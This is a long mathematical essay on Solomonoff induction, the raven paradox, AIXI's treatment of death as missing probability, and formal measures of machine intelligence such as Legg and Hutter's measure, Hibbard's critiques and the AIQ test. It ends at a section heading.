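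Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession produces no spikes in doubt. After $n$ successes in a row, it puts the chance of a failure at $1/(n+2)$. Laplace counted 1,826,213 sunrises since the creation and concluded that the chance of no sunrise tomorrow was 1 in 1,826,215. These chances have an infinite sum as $n$ grows, so anyone who uses the rule must be certain that a failure will come one day. Even a finite population does not help much. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) calculate in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that an observer who has seen 1,000 black ravens out of a million believes that all of them are black with a probability of 0.1%.

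The doubts $2^{-K(t)}$ sum to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, so under the universal prior a true law keeps a positive share of the belief, and that share approaches 1. A prior can achieve this without the spikes. Hutter also considers one that puts half its weight on "all black" and spreads the other half evenly over the possible proportions of black ravens. After 100 black ravens, belief in the law is 99%, and the chance that the next raven is an exception falls smoothly as $1/(n+2)^2$, where $n$ is the number of black ravens seen. The spikes occur because the universal prior gives weight to every computable model, including models in which the law fails at a round number, and those have short programs.

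Hutter admits that fearing doomsday more on day $2^{20}$ looks odd, but he does not think it absurd, because simple numbers sometimes do matter. Engineers expected software to fail on 1 January 2000, the cells of an early embryo double in number, and petals often come in Fibonacci numbers. The finite total also keeps the spikes from being large too often. In addition, nobody knows how many ravens ornithologists have seen or on which day the sun first rose, and averaging over the unknown starting point smooths out the spikes. This last argument works for ravens and sunrises, but it is much weaker for an agent interacting with its environment, because the agent has a complete record of its history and so knows the exact step number.

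### Doubt that outlasts any timetable

The chance that a regularity breaks at the next step can be tiny even when the chance that it eventually breaks is much larger. Let $m(t)$ be the smallest $K(n)$ over all $n \ge t$, so that some step at or after $t$ can be described in $m(t)$ bits. A program that follows the law until that step and breaks it there needs $m(t)$ bits plus a constant, and no data from before the break can refute it. The probability that the law eventually breaks therefore remains at least about $2^{-m(t)}$, as Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*.

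This lower limit goes to zero, because only finitely many numbers have descriptions below any given length. But $m(t)$ cannot pass 100 until $t$ has passed every number with a description of 100 bits or fewer. The largest number with a description of at most $n$ bits, as a function of $n$, is a version of the busy beaver function, so $m(t)$ grows more slowly than any unbounded computable function. A six-state machine, whose table takes about 58 bits, can run for so many steps before halting that the number has to be written as a tower of tens. For at least that long, an agent's doubt that the lever will always pay stays above $2^{-58}$, reduced by a constant factor for the code that simulates the machine. No computable function can give, for each level of confidence, a number of observations guaranteed to reach it.

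The slow convergence concerns belief in statements about all time, not the next prediction. Solomonoff's bound still holds, and a break in the remote future hardly affects what a discounting agent does.

### A black raven against "all ravens are black"

Philosophers of science have argued about such statements since 1945, when Carl Hempel noticed that two plausible principles lead to a strange conclusion. Under the first, Jean Nicod's criterion, seeing an F that is a G raises belief that all Fs are Gs, so a black raven supports "all ravens are black". The second is that evidence for a statement also supports any logically equivalent statement. A green apple supports "all non-black things are non-ravens", which is equivalent to "all ravens are black", so the apple supports the claim about ravens too. Many Bayesians accept this but add that the support is negligible, because non-black things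 vastly outnumber ravens. Rathmanner and Hutter hoped that Solomonoff's prior would give this answer, but nobody had proved that it would.

Leike and Hutter proved instead that the prior violates Nicod's criterion. At each step, the agent observes a black raven, a non-black raven, a black non-raven or a non-black non-raven. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that no non-black raven ever appears. The belief in $H$ is the weight of all programs that fit the data and never print a non-black raven, divided by the weight of all programs that fit the data. Their example is a universal prior that concentrates on three models, with white standing here for any colour but black:

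| World-model | Prior weight | Consistent with $H$? | After one black raven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green apples forever | 1/2 | yes | refuted |
| Black ravens forever | 1/4 | yes | survives |
| One black raven, then white ravens forever | $1/4-\varepsilon$ | no | survives |
| Solomonoff's prior over everything else | $\varepsilon$ | in part | in part |

Before any data, belief in $H$ is at least $1/2 + 1/4 = 75\%$. After one black raven it is at most

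$$\frac{1/4+\varepsilon}{1/2-\varepsilon},$$

which is 53% for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and still just under 75% for $\varepsilon = 0.07$. The raven refuted the apple model, which had supplied two thirds of the support for $H$.

To see when this happens in general, Leike and Hutter sort the programs that fit the data before step $t$ into five classes. Each letter stands for the total weight of one class.

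| Class | Next symbol | White ravens later? |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | wrong | never |
| $B$ | wrong | yes |
| $C$ | right | never |
| $D$ | right | yes |
| $E$ | none, the program has fallen silent | never |

Silent programs count in favour of $H$, because a sequence that stops before any white raven contains none. Belief in $H$ goes from $(A+C+E)/(A+B+C+D+E)$ to $C/(C+D)$. Subtracting one from the other shows that it falls exactly when

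$$AD + DE > BC, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{A+E}{C} > \frac{B}{D}.$$

Belief in $H$ falls when the observation eliminates a larger proportion of the weight for $H$ than of the weight against it. In the example, $A$ is about 1/2, $C$ and $D$ are about 1/4 each, and $B$ and $E$ are close to zero.

### The same effect on every machine

The violation does not depend on the specially chosen reference machine that the example needs. Suppose an agent has seen nothing but green apples for a very long time and is almost sure of $H$. Then a black raven appears. This rules out the programs that predicted another apple and leaves the ones that break the pattern at exactly this step. Some of these go on to print a white raven, which takes only a constant number of extra bits, so they make up at least a fixed fraction of the remaining programs however long the run was. The agent's belief in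 $H$, which had been approaching 1, therefore drops to at least a fixed distance below 1.

Smaller drops can occur without any surprising observation. Suppose the agent sees only black ravens. The programs in $A$ and $B$ break the pattern at step $t$, so each class weighs about $2^{-K(t)}$. $C$ stays above a fixed level because it contains the program for the true sequence, while $D$ shrinks to zero, though no faster than $2^{-m(t)}$. So $BC$ is about $2^{-K(t)}$, and $AD$ is smaller by the factor $D$, which goes to zero. Without silent programs, belief in $H$ would rise with every raven after some point.

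But a program can stop printing at step $t$ without containing $t$. Leike and Hutter construct one that starts from a simple number $n$ and prints the first $n$ ravens. Before each further raven, it searches for a description of the current step number that is shorter than the number's binary digits. At the first step that has no such description, the search never ends. Such a step always lies between $n$ and $4n$, but the program contains only $n$.

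Take $n = 2^{100}$, which needs about 12 bits, and leave out the constants. The program falls silent at some step $t$ with $K(t)$ of at least 100, so $E$ is at least $2^{-12}$ there. $D$ is also at least about $2^{-12}$, because a simple number like $2^{102}$ still lies ahead, where the pattern might break. Hence $DE$ is at least $2^{-24}$, against roughly $2^{-100}$ for $BC$, and 76 bits leave a lot of room for constants. The raven at step $t$ lowers belief in the hypothesis that all ravens are black. There are infinitely many simple values of $n$, so the belief falls infinitely often. (These drops happen at steps with no short description, unlike the spikes at round numbers, and they get smaller and smaller, since their size is at most of the order of $D(A+E)$.)

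Solomonoff's normalisation leaves no probability missing, so $E$ is zero and only $AD$ competes with $BC$. On any computable sequence without white ravens, belief in $H$ therefore falls at most finitely many times. The sudden drop after a run of apples still occurs, and by repeating such surprises Leike and Hutter build an uncomputable sequence on which even the normalised belief falls infinitely often. Whether it does so on random observations is an open question. If each step brings one of the three permitted observations with equal probability, all the competing products shrink at the same rate, and the outcome may depend on the reference machine or on the particular sequence drawn.

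Normalisation also affects ordinary prediction. Leike cites proofs by Lattimore and colleagues that, on sequences in which only some bits are predictable, the probability the normalised prior assigns to the predictable bits goes to 1, while the unnormalised prior's probability may not. Leike also describes an alternative from Péter Gács, which excludes every program that eventually stops producing output. Dividing the resulting prior by a single constant then makes it an ordinary probability measure.

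### Is the criterion at fault?

Leike and Hutter blame Nicod's criterion, not the prior. They borrow an example with two possible worlds from the statistician I. J. Good. One world contains 100 black ravens and a million other birds. The other contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random turns out to be a black raven, which is ten times as likely in the second world. Someone who began with even odds on the two worlds should therefore lower the probability of "all ravens are black" from 50% to about 9%. The criterion fails here under Bayes' rule alone, without any prior over programs.

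Nicod's criterion can fail even for an agent with no data, because that agent still has a prior. In the 75% example, the prior links black ravens to white ones just as background knowledge about the two worlds does for Good's observer. The criterion therefore can't be rescued by saying that it is meant only for someone who knows nothing. Rathmanner and Hutter thought that it held in most situations, even if background knowledge could defeat it. The drop after a run of green apples is also easy to accept, because an observer who has just badly mispredicted one object has reason to be less sure about later ones.

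The reply is less convincing for the endless small drops. These occur even when every observation is a black raven, where no model needs to treat a black raven as a sign of white ones, and they disappear once the silent programs are excluded. They depend on counting silence as support for $H$. That makes sense if silence means that the world has ended, since a world that ends now will never produce a white raven, while a world that continues could still produce one at each further step.

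### Silence as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use silence in this sense and interpret a world-model's missing probability as the agent's chance of dying at the current step. Without a percept, the agent's policy has no history to act on, so the loop stops. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, this is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0.

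Adding the same number to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but it can reverse them when probability is missing, because the reward for being dead stays at 0 while all the others change. When rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids any action certain to kill it, provided that some alternative has positive value. When all rewards are negative, death is the best outcome, and the same agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available.

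*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes a small environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth $2/3$. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them $-2$ and $-1$. Always playing safe is then worth $-2$ and always taking the risk is worth $-1/3$, so the risk becomes the better choice, partly because ending the history early prevents further losses.

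The same paper proposes a different reading, in which the missing probability stands for ignorance about what comes next. A cautious agent then fills the gap with the worst rewards that the environment could pay. The same sums can be done for this reading and for normalisation:

| Treatment of the missing half | Rewards 1 and 2: safe, perilous | Rewards $-2$ and $-1$: safe, perilous |
|---|---|---|
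| Death | 1, 2/3 | −2, −1/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1, 4/3 | −2, −5/3 |
| Normalisation | 1, 2 | −2, −1 |

Shifting the rewards changes the preferred action only under the death reading. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst-case and death readings agree, so the usual scale from 0 to 1 does not show the difference between them. *Value Under Ignorance* finds no strong reason to think that missing probability tends to coincide with real danger. This doubt seems justified, since a program may stop producing output merely because its calculation never finishes. But the paper does not settle on a replacement. Ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and there seems to be no canonical way to normalise.

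Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, leading an agent to destroy itself once it became able to, before it could threaten anyone. They add that a suicidal agent would also be a hazard, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be a serious design problem.

An agent can learn from surviving but not from dying, so its evidence about its own death favours safer world-models. For example, one world-model might give a 10% chance at every step that percepts will stop, which amounts to the agent's death, while its normalised version predicts the same percepts but says they never stop. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky model against the safe one by 0.9. If the odds start even, they favour the safe model by almost 200 to 1 after 50 steps. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next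 step goes to zero along the history it actually experiences, even if the environment is dangerous throughout.

This applies only to the actions the agent takes. An agent that never steps off a cliff gets no evidence about the fall and may always believe that the fall would kill it. If each step along the edge is risky and the agent keeps surviving, it becomes more and more certain that the edge is safe.

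## Weighting test environments by length or by number of states, 2006 to 2013

A prior over world-models can also serve as a marking scheme. Put an agent into every computable environment in turn, and the weights that ranked hypotheses can average its results. A short description of such a measure appeared in 2005, and Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, developed it into a full definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent with policy $\pi$ scores

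$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu},$$

where $E$ contains every computable environment whose rewards never add up to more than 1, and $V^\pi_\mu$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$. The cap on rewards takes the place of discounting. A discount factor would build one planning horizon into the definition, and every horizon is too short for some task: looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Under the cap, each environment sets its own timescale by paying early or late.

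The list of environments is infinite, so the weights have to shrink. Legg and Hutter tied them to complexity because they wanted agents to gain, on average, from using Occam's razor correctly. IQ tests reward it in much the same way. The accepted continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. A complex environment can still be easy, since it may need a very long description yet give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

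The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores low, because chess has a long description and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A learner that records which action has yielded the most reward after each observation scores higher. Planning also raises the score. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest at step $k$ for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$, or climb for no reward and receive $2^{-(k+1)}$ for sliding down at the next step. Over the two steps, climbing yields more than five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward never chooses to climb.

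AIXI has the highest score, for a nearly circular reason. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the value of $\pi$ in the universal mixture, and AIXI is by definition the policy that maximises this value. The test and AIXI must use the same prior and the same reference machine, since an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another.

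Legg and Hutter warned that changing the reference machine could change the relative scores of agents, even though it multiplies each environment's weight by at most a constant factor. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, and suggested limiting the machine's complexity, measured for example by its number of states and symbols.

### Half the score from one environment

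Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, showed how much damage an unrestricted choice can do. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that for any environment $\mu$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a reference machine on which every agent's score satisfies

$$\tfrac12 V^\pi_\mu \;\le\; \Upsilon(\pi) \;<\; \tfrac12 V^\pi_\mu + \varepsilon.$$

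The proof builds the machine. Start with any reference machine $U_0$ and choose $n$ so that $2^{-n} < \varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $n = 10$ will do, since $2^{-10}$ is about 0.00098. The new machine reads its program as follows:

| Program | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | computes $\mu$ |
| between one and ten 0s, then a 1 | runs forever |
| eleven 0s, then $p$ | runs $p$ as $U_0$ would |

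The machine is still universal, because it can run every program of $U_0$ with eleven extra bits. On this machine $K(\mu) = 1$, so $\mu$ has a weight of 1/2. The program for every other environment consists of eleven 0s followed by a program for $U_0$. By Kraft's inequality the weights of those programs on $U_0$ sum to at most 1, so here they sum to at most $2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005. No environment can give a total reward of more than 1, so all the others together add less than 0.0005 to any agent's score.

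Let $\mu$ be chess, with a reward of 1 for winning. Deep Blue now scores about 0.5 if it always wins, while an agent that masters every other computable environment but never wins at chess scores less than 0.0005. If two agents' values at chess differ by 0.001 or more, those values alone determine which agent ranks higher. Hibbard concluded that a measure of this kind needs a constraint on the reference machine, which goes further than Legg and Hutter's caution. The invariance theorem does not solve this problem, because even a very short interpreter of eleven bits divides the weight of every environment except chess by about two thousand.

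### Equal weight for machines of the same size

Hibbard then tried dispensing with program length altogether. In this version the environments are finite-state machines, each of which is a table

$$f : S \times A \to S \times O \times R.$$

The table gives the next state, an observation and a reward for each state and action. The machine starts in state 1, and the agent sees the observations and rewards but not the states. All tables with $n$ states share a total weight $W_n$ equally, and $n$ runs from a lower limit to an upper limit. Each $n$ has its own time limit $M(n)$ and its own set of weights, summing to 1, for the rewards at different steps.

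The upper limit makes the number of environments finite, so the weights need not shrink with size, and the designer may give large machines more weight than small ones. The lower limit keeps a few tiny environments from dominating the score. Hibbard also had a physical motive, since by one estimate the universe can hold at most $10^{90}$ bits, which would make it a finite-state machine with at most $2^{10^{90}}$ states.

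Weighting all tables equally gives more weight to simple behaviours, because more tables produce them. With two states, two actions, one observation and rewards of 0 or 1, each of the four entries in a table has four possible values, which makes 256 tables. In 28 of them, every action always gives a reward of 1, either because the second state is a copy of the first or because the machine never reaches it. A behaviour that needs both states comes from exactly one table. Short programs gain extra weight from duplicates in the same way when padding is allowed.

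### When no state comes back

Hibbard's second proposition shows that if the machines can never enter the same state twice and always have enough states to last until the time limit, every agent gets the same score, whether it is AIXI or picks its actions by coin flip. That score is the average of the possible rewards.

To prove it, fix an agent, a number of states and a time step. Let $P_f(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent, facing table $f$, takes action $a$ in state $s$ at that step, and let $r_f(s,a)$ be the reward in the table's entry for $(s,a)$.

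1. Pick an entry $(s,a)$ and sort the tables into groups whose members differ only in the reward written there. Each possible reward occurs once in every group.
2. The machine visits $s$ at most once, so the agent cannot have seen this reward before it takes its action in $s$. Up to that moment all the tables in a group produce the same history, so $P_f(s,a)$ is the same for all of them.
3. Within each group, then, the reward averages out to $\bar r$, the plain average of the possible rewards, and the agent's choices cannot tilt it.

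Summing over all entries gives

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f}\sum_{s,a} P_f(s,a)\,r_f(s,a) \;=\; \bar r\cdot\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f}\sum_{s,a}P_f(s,a) \;=\; \bar r,$$

where $F$ is the set of tables with that number of states. The last step holds because the probabilities for each table sum to 1. The expected reward is $\bar r$ at every step and for every number of states, so it is also the final score.

The second step of the proof fails whenever a state can recur. For example, machines with a single state, two actions (left and right) and rewards of 0 or 1 have four possible reward tables. Suppose three agents each act twice in these machines. The first always goes left. The second starts with left, then repeats it if the reward was 1 and switches to right if it was 0. The third also starts with left, but switches after a 1 and repeats left after a 0.

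| Left pays | Right pays | Always left | Keep what pays | Leave what pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | | **1** | **1.25** | **0.75** |

The second agent gains because the same entry still applies at the second step. If the machine instead has a new state for the second step, with two entries of its own, a payout in the first state gives no information about them. Each action then pays in half of the tables, and all three agents average 1.

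This is a version of David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem, under which all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all finite problems. Their theorem assumes that an algorithm never tries the same point twice, and Hibbard's ban on repeated states serves the same purpose.

The ban on repeated states is less artificial than it looks. Hibbard argues from the second law of thermodynamics that the physical universe never repeats a state either, yet people learn from experience. The agents in the proof fail because every table gets equal weight. A machine with a clock never repeats a state, but it can still be perfectly regular, for example by rewarding left and not right at every tick. Over ten ticks that behaviour fixes twenty rewards, so only about one table in a million has it, and the irregular tables far outweigh the regular ones.

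Allowing states to recur also helps little when machines are large. If all tables have equal weight and states may recur, each transition leads to a randomly drawn state. As in the birthday problem, the first repeat comes after about $1.25\sqrt n$ steps on average for a machine with $n$ states, which is 1,250 steps for a million states. Until then, every table entry used is new, so no agent can expect to beat the average. A measure that weights all tables of a given size equally can therefore distinguish agents only if the machines are small or the trials are long.

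Hibbard took the result as a reason to return to program length, because a useful measure has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, respond similarly to the no-free-lunch theorems, which people often use to argue that a successful algorithm needs knowledge of its specific domain. They accept the theorems but reject the uniform average the theorems rely on. They argue that one universal bias towards simplicity is enough for all the domains anyone is interested in, and they give a classification algorithm that does well on every problem with compressible structure. Their argument works if the problems worth solving have such structure.

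### Hibbard's other objections

In the two-page conference version of the paper, from 2009, Hibbard lists two points "despite their being discouraged by reviewers". One is that an intelligence measure based on finite-state machines is more realistic, because the universe is finite. This has little bearing on the weights, since one can also rank finite-state machines by program length, as Hibbard eventually did.

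The other point is better. Solomonoff's theory treats programs as answers, so it makes sense to prefer short ones. But Legg and Hutter's measure treats them as questions, and arguably longer programs should count for more because they pose harder questions. A longer question is not necessarily harder, as Legg and Hutter show with a complex environment that always gives reward, and Hibbard concedes that with infinitely many environments the weights must eventually shrink. The objection is still partly right, because the weights need not shrink from the start or halve with each added bit. The halving comes from Solomonoff's theory, and the argument for carrying it over is that agents should do well on average by using Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes measuring performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a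 motive for the definition.

The point about a finite set of environments survives completely, because it is a fact about convergent sums. On any reference machine, a finite number of environments determine all but $\varepsilon$ of every agent's score. A weaker agent that makes lucky early choices in a few simple environments may gain a lead that a better agent cannot recover in all the rest. Leike and Hutter prove something related for a discounted version of the measure. A policy can store AIXI's actions for the first $k$ steps in a lookup table, do anything at all afterwards, and come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 steps are enough to get within 0.01. Such a table would be absurdly large and somebody would have to know what to put in it, but the measure takes no account of either problem. (*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) accepts finiteness openly, replacing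 the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with a weight for its difficulty.)

Hibbard also objected to using the same time weights in every environment. Complex environments take longer to learn, so if most of the weight falls on, for example, the first hundred steps, even the best agent will earn almost no reward in them. This is why the finite model has a separate time limit $M(n)$ for each number of states. The objection applies to any version with a fixed discount and is right for practical tests, but it is weaker against Legg and Hutter's own definition, where some environments give rewards late. The $\sqrt n$ estimate gives another reason for letting the limit grow with the number of states, since an agent in a large random machine needs time just to return to a state it has visited. The drawback, as Hibbard noted, is that speed of learning is also part of intelligence, and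 a measure based only on late rewards leaves it out.

Hibbard's final proposal was to write the environments in an ordinary programming language, without recursion and with a fixed amount of memory, so that they would remain finite-state machines. Programs would have a minimum and a maximum length. Actions and observations would be numbers, because similar situations would then tend to produce similar numbers, and an agent could learn from those similarities even if no situation repeated exactly.

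### A version that runs

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011, published in a conference volume in 2013), Legg and Veness built a working test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Its reference machine runs BF, a minimal language whose eight symbols move a pointer left or right along a tape, raise or lower the number in the current cell, read, write, and open or close a loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth, which writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance.

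At each step the program reads the agent's latest actions from its input tape. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next becomes the observation. To avoid the halting problem, the test discards any program that runs for more than 1,000 computation steps before responding. About 90% of programs stay within this limit. The test also discards programs that lack either a read or a write instruction.

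Nobody has to calculate $K$, because the test draws its programs by Solomonoff's coin-flip recipe. The estimate is then a plain average over $N$ sampled programs $p_i$,

$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V^{\pi}_{p_i},$$

where $\hat V^\pi_{p_i}$ is the reward the agent earned in one trial. Every program for an environment therefore counts, and not just the shortest. Sampling saves an enormous amount of work. In an earlier test that did calculate complexities, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program took over two trillion program runs.

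One bit at the start of each program decides whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards. An agent that acts at random therefore scores 0 on average, because its expected rewards under the two signs cancel. Running every program once with each sign also reduces the noise in the estimate.

Legg and Veness compared six agents, most of them on 10,000 programs. *Random* picks actions at random. *Freq* usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores observations. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation; HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI that learns a world-model and plans by random simulation. In trials of 100,000 steps, their scores rose in that order, from 0 for *Random* to the highest for MC-AIXI. In shorter trials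 all the scores fell, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its richer model takes longer to learn, which fits Hibbard's point about time.

The sampled environments were less trivial than the weighting might suggest. Almost 40% of the valid programs had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness considered programs with fewer than five symbols uninteresting. But a sizable share had twenty or more, and Legg and Veness could not understand many of those with thirty. The finite set of environments that determines nearly all of the score can therefore be very large, since nine instructions make about $10^{19}$ strings of length twenty.

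Legg and Veness could answer Hibbard's first proposition only from experience. They accepted that bad reference machines exist but expected a simple and natural one to behave sensibly, and BF was the first and only machine they tried. Changing the number of symbols, the size of the observations or the computation limit left the results qualitatively the same. This is some evidence about BF and its close variants, but not about reference machines in general. Summing over programs also adds a weakness. Hibbard had noted that it would allow someone to build a reference machine that divides nearly all the weight equally among the non-repeating machines of one size. All agents would have almost the same AIQ on that reference machine.

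A rival test from the same period used environments with 3, 6 or 9 states and random transitions between them. Humans did no better on it than simple Q-learning. Random transitions produce little structure, and Legg and Veness suspected that such patterns suit algorithms better than people.

### Replications and a symmetric version

Ondřej Vadinský, in Prague, repeated the AIQ experiments with newly sampled programs. In the slides *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) reports that *Freq* and the three Q-learners came within 1.4 points of their original scores at every trial length. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher in trials of 1,000 steps and 4.3 lower in trials of 100,000, perhaps because its original settings were unknown. The ranking by best score stayed the same.

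MC-AIXI's score depended heavily on its settings. Vadinský ran it in 840 configurations, which averaged 47.5 in the longest trials. Those that planned only one step ahead averaged 39.8, and those that planned two to five steps ahead averaged 49.5. Planning more than one step ahead therefore helped across a large sample of environments, as it did in the playground slide example.

When Vadinský increased the number of available actions, the scores of every agent except *Freq* fell and the ranking changed, whereas Legg and Veness had reported no qualitative difference. The agents may have been too finely tuned to the default of five symbols. In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) judges the test reliable overall but dependent on its reference machine and sensitive to its settings, and adds that the small differences between agents may mean its environments are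 not yet complex enough. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) tested two deep reinforcement learning methods, VPG and PPO. With enough training, both reached about the same maximum as Q-learning, but with little training the differences were large, and PPO learned faster than VPG.

AIQ's sign bit later found its way back into the theory. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allow rewards between −1 and 1 and give every environment $\mu$ a dual $\bar\mu$, which is the same except that all its rewards have the opposite sign. The dual $\bar\pi$ of an agent acts as $\pi$ would if it mistook rewards for punishments. If the reference machine gives $\mu$ and $\bar\mu$ the same complexity, then

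$$\Upsilon(\bar\pi) = -\Upsilon(\pi).$$

An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0. Adding a bit to the front of each program can make any reference machine symmetric, provided the encoding of histories is suitable.

This removes credit for blind luck, but it does not stop Hibbard's construction. If the sign bit is added to the machine built around chess, chess and its dual each get a weight of 1/4, while all other environments together still get at most $2^{-11}$. The score then depends on how well an agent wins when winning is rewarded and loses when losing is rewarded. Alexander and Hutter suggest that this sensitivity could be useful, since there are many kinds of intelligence and one could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess-like environments have short programs. That is a reasonable way to build a chess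 test, but it abandons the claim to a single universal score.

Averaging over many reference machines would not restore that claim, because the average would be another universal mixture, and one would have to choose weights over the machines instead of a single machine. Young concludes that any attempt to single out a class of "natural" machines would have to restrict those weights as well.

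## How the choice of reference machine limits what an agent learns, 2010 to 2026

A predictor with a poor reference machine makes extra mistakes, but each mistake helps to correct it. An agent may not correct itself this way, because its prior also affects which actions it tries, and so which of its errors it discovers. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would still act optimally in the long run, at least on average, in every computable environment. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that it does not, and extended the result to every fixed prior.

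According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. Roughly, each experiment sacrifices the same amount of reward, but every failure lowers the reward the agent expects from the next one. At some point it stops experimenting, even if one more attempt would have succeeded.

### What no agent can achieve

Lattimore and Hutter went on to ask whether any agent could do better, Bayesian or not. Write $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ for the highest value that any policy could have in the environment $\mu$ after the history $h_t$. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class,

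$$V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0.$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first $n$ steps goes to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes if they become rare enough.

No agent is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount. In a variant of the lever example, leaving the lever alone pays 0.5 and pulling it pays 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. At the start of a run of three pulls, the agent's value is at most $0.5 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.36$, while the optimum is 0.5. A strongly optimal agent must therefore stop making such runs after some step $T$. A second lever behaves identically up to step $T$, but afterwards pays 1 on the third pull in a row and on every pull that continues the run. The agent sees the same percepts at both levers, so it never makes three pulls in a row after step $T$ at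 the second lever either. Its value there is at most 0.5, while pulling every time would be worth 0.81, so a gap of at least 0.31 remains forever.

No computable policy meets the weak standard. For any computable policy, there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses, so the policy earns nothing. Lattimore and Hutter are not very worried by this, because such an environment has to be about as complex as the policy, and environments this adversarial are rare. They mention one exception, an environment that is itself a learning agent.

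If the reward at step $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, no policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. This discount makes an agent very patient, because at step $t$ half of the remaining weight lies more than $t$ steps ahead. A hidden reward can therefore be worth finding even if the test takes as many steps as the agent has already taken, but an agent that keeps making such tests does too poorly on average to be weakly optimal.

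Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly optimal agent for geometric discounting. It goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step $n$ it also has a probability of $1/n$ of starting a burst of about $\log n$ random actions. Only about a hundred of the first million steps are random, but the bursts never stop and they grow longer than any fixed horizon, so the agent will eventually, by chance, perform every short test that matters.

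Under both standards, an agent that enters an inescapable trap counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from then on.

### A prior that makes every action equal

Orseau's result holds for every fixed prior, so it does not depend on a bad choice of machine. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice can do more harm, by building two universal priors that make AIXI behave badly.

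The indifference prior is for an agent that cares about only its first $m$ steps. Let there be two actions, 0 and 1, and start from any reference machine $U$. Every program for the new machine $U'$ begins with $m$ extra bits $s_1 \dots s_m$. $U'$ runs the rest of the program as $U$ would, except that it swaps the two actions at step $k$ whenever $s_k = 1$. The resulting mixture is

$$\xi'(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = 2^{-m}\sum_{s}\xi(e_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m}\oplus s),$$

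where $a \oplus s$ is the action sequence after the swaps. As $s$ runs through all $2^m$ strings, so does $a \oplus s$, whatever the actions were. The right-hand side is therefore the same for every action sequence, and the agent expects the same rewards whatever it does.

In the lever example, a model in which the next pull pays 1 and leaving the lever alone pays 0.5 has a counterpart of equal length with the two payouts exchanged, so either action has an expected reward of 0.75. Experience cannot break the tie, because even if ten steps reveal the first ten swap bits, the eleventh is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. AIXI's behaviour therefore depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

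Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer and is tailored to one lifetime length. If the agent lives longer than $m$ steps on the same machine, the theorem no longer applies.

### A prior that enforces a policy

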